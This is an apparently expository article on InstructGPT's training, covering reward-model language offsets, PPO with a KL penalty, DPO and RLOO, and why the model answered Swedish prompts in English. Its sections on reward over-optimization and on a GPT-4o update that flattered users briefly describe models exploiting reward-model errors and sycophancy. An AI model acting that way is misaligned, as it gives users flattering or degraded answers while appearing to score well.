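$$\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)+f(x)\big)-\big(r_\theta(x,y_l)+f(x)\big)=r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

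Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such an $f(x)$. They prove that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy, where the policy is the language model that reinforcement learning trains. The policy chooses among answers to the prompt it has received, so a bonus that every answer gets does not affect the choice. The result applies to the best possible policy, but not to every step of training toward it.

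The reward model's zero point was arbitrary, so OpenAI shifted the scores before PPO to make labelers' demonstrations average 0. Applying the same shift to all prompts does not make scores comparable between prompts, so a Swedish answer that scores 1 is not necessarily better than an English answer to a different prompt that scores 0. OpenAI used average scores to choose among its supervised models, but it scored them all on the same validation prompts, so any constant added to a prompt's scores affected every model equally.

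In newer reward models, these constants differ by language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models on the same prompts and answers in English and in professional translations into 22 other languages. On average, English received the lowest scores and Greek the highest. One poor answer to a question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, although the model correctly scored a better answer higher in both languages. Comparing answers only within each language cannot reveal such an offset.

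Subtracting each language's average score removes only part of the problem. Zhou and colleagues set one cutoff at the median score and measured the share of answers in each language that scored above it. The gap between the languages with the highest and lowest shares averaged 33.4 percentage points before the correction and 11.6 after it. Some of the remaining gap exists because scores vary more in English than in Persian or Hindi. Translation also raises or lowers some answers' scores more than others, which no single correction per language can fix.

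In this experiment, the prompt and the answer were always in the same language, so the offset could come from either one. An offset from the prompt cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, but an offset from the answer can change which one scores higher. Suppose the reward model gives a Swedish prompt's Swedish answer 0.4 and its English answer 0.7. The predicted chance that a labeler prefers the Swedish answer is 43%. Adding 3 to both scores leaves it at 43%, while adding 3 to the Swedish answer alone raises it to 94%.

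The reward model can learn directly how a Swedish answer compares with an English one only from rankings that contain both. If all the answers to a Swedish prompt were in Swedish, the reward model could learn from their ranking which one was best, but not whether an English answer would have been worse. It would still score an English answer, based on what it had generalized from other prompts.

OpenAI's data probably included some rankings that mixed English answers with answers in another language, since the finished InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. The paper does not report how many. Labelers had no rule about which language an answer should be in, so those who did not speak Swedish may have favored an English answer to a Swedish instruction because they could read it without a translator.

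## InstructGPT's reinforcement learning and its results in English

In the third stage, the language model wrote answers to customers' prompts, the reward model scored them, and PPO made high-scoring answers more likely. Labelers took no part in this loop, so any bias in the reward model's scores, such as higher scores for English answers to Swedish prompts, could pass to the language model uncorrected.

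### One training step

Each round of training used 512 prompts from the roughly 31,000 that customers had submitted. The policy wrote an answer of up to about 1,000 tokens to each, picking every token at random according to its own probabilities. The reward model then gave the finished answer a single score, $r_\theta(x,y)$. From that score, OpenAI subtracted a penalty for departing from the supervised model:

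$$R(x,y)=r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives to the whole answer, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the lightly fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from which PPO started. The weight $\beta$ was 0.02. The logarithm's average over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the subtracted term is called the KL penalty. The penalty is zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical.

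Suppose the policy makes every token of a 100-token answer 1.2 times as likely as the supervised model did. The logarithm of the probability ratio for the whole answer is $100 \times \log 1.2 \approx 18.2$, and the penalty is 0.36. The change increases the total reward only if it raises the reward model's score by more than 0.36, which corresponds to labelers preferring the new answer to the old one about 59% of the time.

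According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the penalty keeps the policy from settling on a single kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained.

### From rewards to updates

Whether a reward is good depends on what the policy usually gets, so PPO uses the value function to predict, from the prompt and the answer so far, the reward still to come. The advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted reward. If the value function predicts 0.3 and the answer receives 0.8, the advantage is 0.5, and PPO raises the probability of the tokens in that answer. If the advantage is negative, PPO lowers their probability. In practice, OpenAI computed an advantage for each token, using the value function's predictions throughout the answer.

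The value function started as a copy of the 6-billion-parameter reward model, which could already distinguish good answers from bad ones. The value function and the policy shared no parameters. Stiennon and colleagues had separated the two networks because early updates to a shared value function could damage the pretrained policy.

An accurate value function also cancels out any constant that the reward model adds to every answer to a prompt, so the advantages stay the same. If the value function hasn't learned the constant, the updates are noisier. But if the reward model adds a bonus only to Swedish answers, those answers have higher advantages, and PPO trains the policy to produce them more often.

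PPO also limits how much any update can gain from changing a token's probability. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, divide the token's new probability by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. With $\rho_t$ for this ratio and $\hat{A}_t$ for the advantage, PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

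The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. OpenAI set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12, then stays flat. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.08 doesn't increase the objective any further. If an update moves the probability in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the full loss, so a later update can still correct the mistake.

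On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues found that PPO scored 0.82 with this limit, called clipping, and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. Clipping probably mattered much less for InstructGPT. OpenAI split each batch into eight groups of 64 answers and used each group for one update, so the policy had changed little by the last update. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to Basics* that when they trained other language models this way, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference.

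### The full objective

For the models they call InstructGPT, the researchers added a second term that continues ordinary pretraining:

$$\mathrm{objective}(\phi)=E_{(x,y)\sim\pi_\phi}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim \mathrm{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi_\phi(x)\big]$$

The first average is over customers' prompts and the policy's answers to them, and the second is over text from GPT-3's pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues call the method PPO-ptx when $\gamma$ is 27.8 and plain PPO when it is 0.

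Training lasted 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one answer, split into 500 batches with 4,000 updates in total. Each prompt came up about eight times. If 1% to 4% of these prompts were in languages other than English, as in the whole dataset, the policy answered such prompts between 2,560 and 10,240 times.

### The best possible policy

Without the pretraining term, a short calculation shows which policy would score highest. For one prompt, the average reward minus the KL penalty is

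$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Because $r_\theta=\beta\log e^{r_\theta/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, since it need not add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x)$, turns it into one:

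$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as an update of beliefs that starts from the supervised model and uses the reward as evidence. They also point out that without the penalty, the best policy gives the highest-scoring answer every time, even if a slightly different answer scores almost as well.

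With a KL penalty weight of 0.02, small differences in reward have large effects. If one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by $e^{5}\approx 148$. In the earlier example, where labelers choose the hedged answer 60% of the time, the multiplier is $1.5^{50}$, or about 640 million. The best policy would hedge almost every time, despite the penalty.

The same arithmetic applies to the choice of language. Suppose the supervised model answers a Swedish prompt in English 90% of the time and in Swedish 10% of the time, with only one possible answer in each language. The best policy then writes Swedish 94% of the time if the Swedish answer scores 0.1 higher, and 0.07% of the time if the English answer does. A gap of 0.1 is tiny, since it means labelers would prefer the higher-scoring answer only 52.5% of the time.

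In practice, training may not get close to this policy. The formula covers every possible answer, but PPO learns only from answers that the policy writes, and it had about eight attempts at each prompt. If the supervised model writes a fluent Swahili answer once in a million attempts, the policy will almost certainly never try that answer, so a high reward for it makes no difference. The policy could still improve through what it learns from other prompts. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish between a reward that defines the wrong target and training that fails to reach the right one.

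### Over-optimizing the reward model

The exponential amplifies the reward model's errors as much as its correct judgments. If the reward model scores an answer 0.1 too high, that error multiplies the answer's odds by 148. As training continues, the policy produces more answers that the reward model overrates, and quality can fall while the score keeps rising, a problem known as over-optimization.

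Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in the InstructGPT setup. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they let InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model play the part of the humans. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one. The large model's score first rose and then fell, closely following the curve

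$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and any training past that point makes the answers worse. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better results. A larger policy reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one.

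Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. OpenAI's rankings in languages other than English contained roughly 2,000 to 48,000 comparisons in total, spread over at least 20 languages, which means that few of those languages can have had 2,000 each. For most of them, InstructGPT's reward model probably depended on what it had learned from English comparisons.

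Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far to optimize for a given number of comparisons. In their theory, the achievable improvement grows roughly with $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on the policy's KL divergence. Increasing $M$ from 1,000 to a million doubles $\log M$ and raises the achievable improvement by about 41%, as long as $K$ grows too. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, closely matched the theory.

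Although neither study compared languages, the second suggests a problem for a model like InstructGPT. The right amount of optimization depends on the number of comparisons, but OpenAI used the same KL weight for every prompt. A weight that suited English, which had hundreds of thousands of comparisons, may have allowed too much optimization in languages that had only a few hundred.

The two OpenAI papers seem to disagree about the KL penalty, but both results can be true. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve answers at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers gave the highest ratings to models trained with a penalty weight of about 0.01 to 0.02, and low ratings to those trained with a weight of 0 or 2. When the length of training is fixed, a penalty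 can keep the policy from going past the point where its answers are best, even if stopping sooner would have worked equally well.

### DPO and RLOO

Later work on other languages often replaces PPO with one of two simpler methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, follows from the formula for the best policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

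$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss leaves a loss for the policy itself:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

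Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer, $y_w$, relative to the other one, $y_l$. It needs no separate reward model or value function, and the policy generates no answers during training. In GPT-4 evaluations of forum post summaries, DPO's output beat the human-written summary 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO.

DPO can over-optimize as well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* finds that the curve from Gao and colleagues also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the large reward model.

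PPO can train a model on Swedish prompts even if nobody has ranked any answers to them, whereas standard DPO trains it only on the pairs of ranked answers in its dataset. If those pairs are all in English, any change in the model's Swedish answers has to come from cross-lingual transfer.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) keeps the reward model but drops the value function. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and the advantage of each answer is its reward minus the average reward of the others. If four answers receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, the last has an advantage of 0.6.

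PPO needs up to four models in memory at once: the policy, the supervised model, the reward model and the value function. For the largest InstructGPT, these had 362 billion parameters in total. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that dropping the value function saves memory. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO, which has no value function, also gave better results than PPO and DPO on all the summarization and dialogue data they tried.

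### What the labelers preferred

To test InstructGPT, labelers compared its answers with those of other models on prompts from customers who had supplied none of the training prompts. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 3 points. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

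GPT-3 was at a disadvantage because it had received no examples of how to follow an instruction. Two of the researchers therefore each spent an hour competing to find the text that would best prepare GPT-3 for instructions. With the winning text in front of every prompt, GPT-3 did better, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT in 71% of comparisons. The test prompts may also have favored InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier versions of it, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

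Labelers also preferred InstructGPT to the largest SFT model in about 73% of comparisons, so the gains did not come from demonstrations alone. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a cheaper kind of instruction tuning. They trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to these models in 78% and 79% of comparisons, respectively. The researchers attribute this to a difference in tasks. Public collections contain mostly tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, while customers mostly asked for open-ended writing and ideas.

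InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarizing an article, labelers found invented material in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT also did better on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. When the prompt contained a few sample questions and answers, automatic graders rated 69% of answers from the largest InstructGPT model both true and informative, compared with 25% for GPT-3.

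InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3 on two tests of bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ only in, for example, the gender of a mechanic, and measured how evenly each model divided its probability between the two. On a scale where 1 means no preference, GPT-3 scored 0.735 on Winogender and 0.410 on CrowS-Pairs, while InstructGPT scored 0.737 and 0.413. An instruction to be respectful and unbiased lowered InstructGPT's scores to 0.696 and 0.243. Lower scores count as more bias, but the measure registers any strong preference between the two sentences, whether or not it matches a stereotype.

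### Lost abilities and PPO-ptx

Plain PPO lowered the model's scores on several standard English tests, an effect that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". In three of the tests below (SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC), the model answers questions about a passage. In HellaSwag, it chooses the most sensible continuation of a text. The scores are for the 175-billion-parameter models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

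| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, with examples in the prompt | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuADv2, without examples | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, without examples | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| QuAC, with examples | 45.38 | 36.00 | 46.99 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO-ptx recovered most of the lost performance when the prompt contained examples, and labelers liked its answers about as much as those of plain PPO. Without examples, it recovered much less, especially on DROP. The SFT model's score on DROP had also fallen, to 15.79, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause of the loss. PPO also did much worse at translating French into English, and PPO-ptx recovered part of that loss.

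The researchers also tested a stronger KL penalty, which holds the policy closer to a reference model, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They used GPT-3 as the reference and left out the pretraining term. Even when they raised the penalty's weight in steps to 2.0, 100 times the usual value, the SQuADv2 and DROP scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. In contrast, a pretraining weight of 20 or more restored both scores at that model size.

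A likely reason is that the two terms apply to different text. The KL penalty compares the models only on answers to customers' prompts, so the policy can change on reading tests without increasing the penalty. The pretraining term covers everything in GPT-3's pretraining data.

This difference could matter even more for other languages. Nearly all the customers' prompts were in English, so the KL penalty did little to prevent changes in the policy's Swedish or Swahili. The pretraining term did include other languages. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every episode, or about two million in total. If these had the same mix of languages as GPT-3's training data, they contained about 2,300 examples' worth of Swedish and about six of Swahili. PPO-ptx may therefore have protected the model's Swedish to some extent, while its Swahili depended on indirect effects, but none of OpenAI's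 tests would have shown this difference.

Preliminary experiments suggested that using 32 pretraining examples per episode would improve human ratings further, but training took several times as long. Even with eight examples per episode, training took twice as long as it did without the pretraining term.

### The cost of tuning

Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and PPO-ptx took 60, about 1.6% of the pretraining total. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that, for their customers' tasks, tuning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

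### What OpenAI still used in 2025 and 2026

Training after pretraining has changed since InstructGPT. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how it followed a single sequence of SFT, reward modeling and reinforcement learning in 2022 and 2023. By 2024, open recipes had added DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In 2026, developers often train several specialist models and merge them into one.

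OpenAI kept the broad outline of InstructGPT's training in later models. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post about a GPT-4o update that flattered users, describes SFT on ideal answers written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. InstructGPT's ratings came from one reward model, but the newer ratings combine several signals, including correctness, safety and users' thumbs up or down. The post does not name the reinforcement learning algorithm, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still used PPO.

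OpenAI's 2026 documents show that it still uses human data and reinforcement learning. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI lists material from users and human trainers among the training data and says its models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. For GPT-6 Astra, released later that year, OpenAI reports alignment improvements ranging from the pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. It describes that model's training text as a multilingual mixture of more than 10 trillion tokens, including both human-generated and synthetic text.

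## InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 in languages other than English

Ouyang and colleagues published two examples of InstructGPT's responses to requests in languages other than English. Both requests ask for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT answered the French request in French but the Swedish one mostly in English.

### Two stories about a frog

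GPT-3 did not write a story in either case. It continued the French request with three more story ideas, including one about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. It continued the Swedish request with writing exercises, such as describing one's future wife. Both continuations are in the language of the request and would fit on a page of school assignments.

InstructGPT's French story roughly follows the request. The frog jumps into a time machine, lands in an ancient city and admires its temples, although it crosses the Roman forum before reaching Greece. The French is readable, but the narration slips from the past tense into the present, and the time machine is called a "machine temporelle", which looks like a literal translation from English.

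In the answer to the Swedish request, a frog hops down a muddy path, steps through a stone door into ancient Greece and goes home at the end of the day. The text uses "frog" twice and "groda", the Swedish word, twice. InstructGPT had evidently interpreted the request correctly, and GPT-3's continuation shows that the model had learned at least some written Swedish in pretraining. The failure was in the choice of language, and researchers now use the term "language confusion" for answering wholly or partly in a language the user did not want.

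The French request ends with "en français", while the Swedish one doesn't name a language for the story. GPT-3's training data also had 16 times as many words in French as in Swedish. Either difference could explain why only the Swedish answer came out in English. Adding "på svenska" to the Swedish request would have helped separate the two explanations, but the paper includes no such test.

Each example is also a single attempt. The researchers picked the prompts to illustrate a behavior and then showed random answers. They sampled InstructGPT at temperature 1, so it drew each token at random according to the probabilities it had predicted, and a second attempt might have come out in another language. Even if InstructGPT wrote Swedish half the time, one attempt could easily have come out in English, so the English story only makes it unlikely that the model wrote Swedish more than about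 95% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues write in the main text that InstructGPT "often" answered in English when the instruction was in another language, but in the caption under the French example they write "sometimes". They say they did not track the behavior quantitatively, so the paper gives no rate for Swedish or any other language.

### French-to-English translation at each stage

The InstructGPT paper's French-to-English test contains 1,500 sentences. The prompt tells the model to translate from French into English, then gives a sentence such as "Je suis payé de manière décente, mais pas de manière extravagante." The researchers scored the results with BLEU, which has this formula:

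$$\mathrm{BLEU}=100\cdot B\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of all $n$-word sequences in the model's translations that also occur in the human versions. The factor $B$ lowers the score if the model's translations are shorter overall than the human ones, and is 1 otherwise.

BLEU penalizes free translations as well as wrong ones. If the human translation of the French sentence is "I am paid decently, but not extravagantly," a model that writes "I am paid a decent salary, but not an extravagant one" has kept the meaning. But if punctuation marks count as words, only 7 of its 13 words match the human translation, along with 4 of 12 pairs, 2 of 11 triples and none of the four-word sequences.

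| Model | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion | 175 billion, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 30.65 | 34.99 | 38.92 | 39.93 |
| SFT | 25.56 | 33.25 | 36.90 | 35.07 |
| PPO | 19.85 | 25.22 | 24.16 | 26.58 |
| PPO-ptx | 25.77 | 30.41 | 34.28 | 36.76 |

The first three columns are for prompts without examples. At the largest size, plain PPO scored 14.8 points below GPT-3, and PPO-ptx recovered 10.1 of those points. Plain PPO scored lowest of the four methods at every size, and it was the only method whose 175-billion-parameter model did worse than its 6-billion-parameter model.

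Some of the drop could come from the test itself. It cut off each answer at the first line break, so a model that opened with a remark before the translation would have lost points even if its French was as good as before. The prompts in the last column included 15 solved examples, which made the expected format clear. Plain PPO gained only 2.4 points from them, so confusion about the format was probably not the main problem. Freer translation is still a possible explanation, since labelers may have preferred natural wording to literal wording, and BLEU doesn't distinguish a free translation from a bad one.

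The pretraining mix may have helped because it kept French in the training. PPO-ptx used about two million pretraining examples, and if 1.82% of that text was French, as in GPT-3's data, the mix included the equivalent of about 37,000 French examples. The PPO prompts in all languages other than English probably supplied at most about 10,000 episodes. The mix also included much ordinary English prose, which may have kept the model's wording closer to that of human translators. With half as many pretraining examples, the model's loss on pretraining text often rose during training. PPO was therefore moving the model away from that text, and the smaller amount of it was not enough to prevent this.

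The software that computed BLEU did not report margins of error. For a test of 1,500 sentences, the margin is usually about one point, so the 2.0-point gap between GPT-3 and the SFT model is fairly small, but the drop for plain PPO is far too large to be chance. GPT-3, PPO-ptx and PPO also rank in the same order at all three model sizes, which supports this.

PPO started from a separate, more lightly tuned model than the one in the SFT row, so the difference between the two rows doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. The lighter tuning had probably preserved more of GPT-3's ability to translate. If so, reinforcement learning lowered the largest model's score by more than the 12.7 points between the rows.

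The test also doesn't measure the failure in the Swedish example, because its output is always English and the prompt names the language. A model could score well and still write poor French or answer Swedish speakers in English.

### How a small score gap could change the language

The formula for the best possible policy shows how reinforcement learning could have caused the switch to English. It multiplies each answer's probability under the supervised model by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is 0.02.

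The following numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published real ones. Suppose the supervised model answers a Swedish prompt in Swedish 70% of the time and in English 30% of the time, with one possible answer in each language. If the English answer scores 0.05 higher, the odds of Swedish become

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\,e^{-0.05/0.02}\approx\frac{2.33}{12.2}\approx 0.19$$

The best policy then answers in Swedish about 16% of the time. With a gap of 0.1, the share falls to 1.5%. A gap of 0.05 means that the reward model predicts labelers will prefer the English answer in 51.2% of comparisons, a difference too small to notice in practice. Even a gap of 0.017 would make the two languages equally likely.

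The KL penalty does little to prevent this. Moving from 70% to 16% Swedish adds a penalty of about 0.013 but raises the average score by 0.027, so the switch increases the policy's net reward.

How far the language shifts also depends on the supervised model's habits:

| Swedish answers from the supervised model | Best policy if English scores 0.05 higher | Best policy if English scores 0.1 higher |
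|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.07% |
| 70% | 16% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 61% | 11% |
| 99% | 89% | 40% |

A supervised model that almost always replies in the user's language is much harder to shift to English than one that usually does.

Real prompts have many possible answers in each language. The shift between languages then depends on how the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the supervised model's answers compares between them, rather than on the gap between two scores. The highest-scoring answers contribute most to that average. Suppose every Swedish answer scores 0.5, while half the English answers score 0.4 and the other half 0.6. The two languages have the same average score, but the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is 74 times as high for English, and the share of Swedish falls from 70% to 3%.

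So the policy could stop answering in Swedish even if the reward model had no bias against the language. The policy had been trained on far more English, and its best English stories were probably better than its best Swedish ones. A reward model that scored only the quality of the story would then favor English. To make up the difference, it would have to give Swedish answers enough extra credit for being in Swedish, and OpenAI's labelers had no rule telling them to give such credit.

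PPO could easily have detected this difference. If the policy wrote Swedish 70% of the time, all eight or so of its attempts at a prompt would be in the same language only about 6% of the time, so nearly every prompt would have produced responses in both languages to compare.

The direction of the gap is a guess, however. English got the lowest average scores in the four newer reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested, although the prompt changed language along with the answer. If Swedish answers scored 0.05 higher than English ones, the best policy in the example would write Swedish 97% of the time.

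### Supervised fine-tuning as the cause

The switch to English may have happened before reinforcement learning began, because the mostly English demonstrations also fit a rule of always answering in English. If the model learned that rule, it would already have answered most Swedish prompts in English when PPO started. If the scores favored neither language, PPO's objective would not have rewarded answering in Swedish instead.

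GPT-3's Swedish continuation is equally consistent with this explanation and the one based on rewards. It suggests that the tuning as a whole caused the switch, but the tuning included both supervised and reinforcement learning, and comparing GPT-3 with InstructGPT cannot separate their effects.

Reinforcement learning could also have made English more likely without any comparison between English and Swedish answers. Almost every answer PPO rewarded was in English, and since all languages share the same parameters, some of those updates may have made English more likely in response to other prompts too. But nearly all the answers PPO made less likely were also in English, so the overall effect is hard to predict. The pretraining mix probably counteracted any shift toward English, because most documents continue in the language they began in.

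These causes could have acted together. For instance, supervised fine-tuning might have reduced the share of Swedish answers from nearly 100% to 70%, and a small gap in scores would then have been enough to cause the rest of the decline.

OpenAI could have tested this with the models it already had. It could have given GPT-3, the PPO starting model and the finished InstructGPT the same Swedish instructions, many times each, to see at which stage English replaced Swedish in the answers. It could also have run the reward model on a Swedish answer and a faithful English translation of it, with the same Swedish prompt, to see whether the model scored one language higher. The InstructGPT paper reports neither experiment.

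### Which GPT-3.5 models used a reward model

OpenAI sold several versions of GPT-3.5, and only some of them went through reinforcement learning, so comparing them seems to offer another way to separate the stages. For months, though, people outside the company were wrong about which versions those were. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects an earlier post that had blamed RLHF for the odd behavior of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained with a different method called FeedME, short for "feedback made easy".

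The InstructGPT paper had encouraged the mistake, since it applied the name "InstructGPT" to models trained with PPO, while OpenAI used the same name for a wider range of products. OpenAI later published an index of its models for researchers, which cleared up most of the confusion:

| Model | Base model | Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | SFT on demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
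| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | PPO against a reward model |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | GPT-3.5 | Improved version of text-davinci-003, optimized for chat |

The last of these is a ChatGPT model. Until the index appeared, outsiders did not know the name GPT-3.5 or that text-davinci-002 had a different base model from its predecessor.

FeedME is a form of supervised fine-tuning. Labelers rated the overall quality of answers by OpenAI's models from 1 to 7, and OpenAI trained the new model to imitate the answers rated 7, along with human-written demonstrations. During training, the model received no score for its own attempts and learned nothing directly from answers with low ratings.

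This makes FeedME less likely than PPO to turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Take the same invented starting point, a model that answers in Swedish 70% of the time, and suppose that labelers give a 7 to 25% of its Swedish answers and 30% of its English ones. Among the answers with a 7, the share of Swedish is

$$\frac{0.7\times 0.25}{0.7\times 0.25+0.3\times 0.30}\approx 0.66$$

A model that imitated these answers perfectly would write Swedish 66% of the time. Under PPO's objective, a preference of only 51.2% lowered the best policy's share of Swedish to 16%. Repeating the FeedME procedure would add to the effect, but each round would change the odds only by the ratio between the two rates.

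If OpenAI's reward model favored English answers, text-davinci-003 should have switched to English more often than text-davinci-002. But a difference between the two models would be weak evidence of what the reward model favored.

Human ratings shaped both models, so the comparison is between two ways of using feedback and cannot show how a model trained without feedback would have behaved. OpenAI also took the top-rated answers for FeedME from all its models. If those included models trained with PPO, text-davinci-002 may have learned some of their behavior by imitation.

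The training data may have differed too. According to OpenAI's index, its models generally used the best datasets available at the time, so two models trained with the same method could have used different data. text-davinci-003 came out months after text-davinci-002, and its training may have included more prompts in other languages, better demonstrations or new labelers. OpenAI has not published which languages were in either model's tuning data. It is also unclear whether PPO started from a model trained on demonstrations alone or from one already trained with FeedME.

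ChatGPT also differs in that OpenAI optimized it for conversation. A controlled test would start from one supervised model and train it twice on the same prompts, changing only the reward model or leaving out reinforcement learning.

### Translation and other tests of GPT-3.5

Researchers outside OpenAI began testing GPT-3.5 in many languages in early 2023. *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (Hendy, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2023) covers text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, so it includes models trained with FeedME and models trained with PPO. The researchers tested 18 translation directions, such as German to English and English to Hausa, a language of Nigeria and Niger. The GPT models were competitive with the best translation systems in high-resource languages but much more limited in low-resource ones.

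*ChatGPT MT* (Robinson, Ogayo and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 204 languages. ChatGPT did worse than conventional translation software in 84.1% of the languages covered, although it matched or beat such software in some high-resource languages. Among the language features examined, the amount of available text best predicted how well ChatGPT did relative to the other systems. ChatGPT was at a particular disadvantage in African languages.

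Translation prompts tell the model which language to write, so these results mainly reflect how well it understands and writes each language. A model that translates Swedish well could still answer a Swedish question in English. The importance of available text also suggests that pretraining is the main source of the differences between languages. Tuning could have widened or narrowed them, but neither study can show this because neither tested the base model before and after tuning.

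*MEGA* (Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023) compared text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 with smaller multilingual models fine-tuned for each task, using 16 datasets that cover 70 languages and tasks other than translation. The smaller models did considerably better in low-resource languages, especially those that do not use the Latin alphabet. The gap was smaller for GPT-4 but remained.

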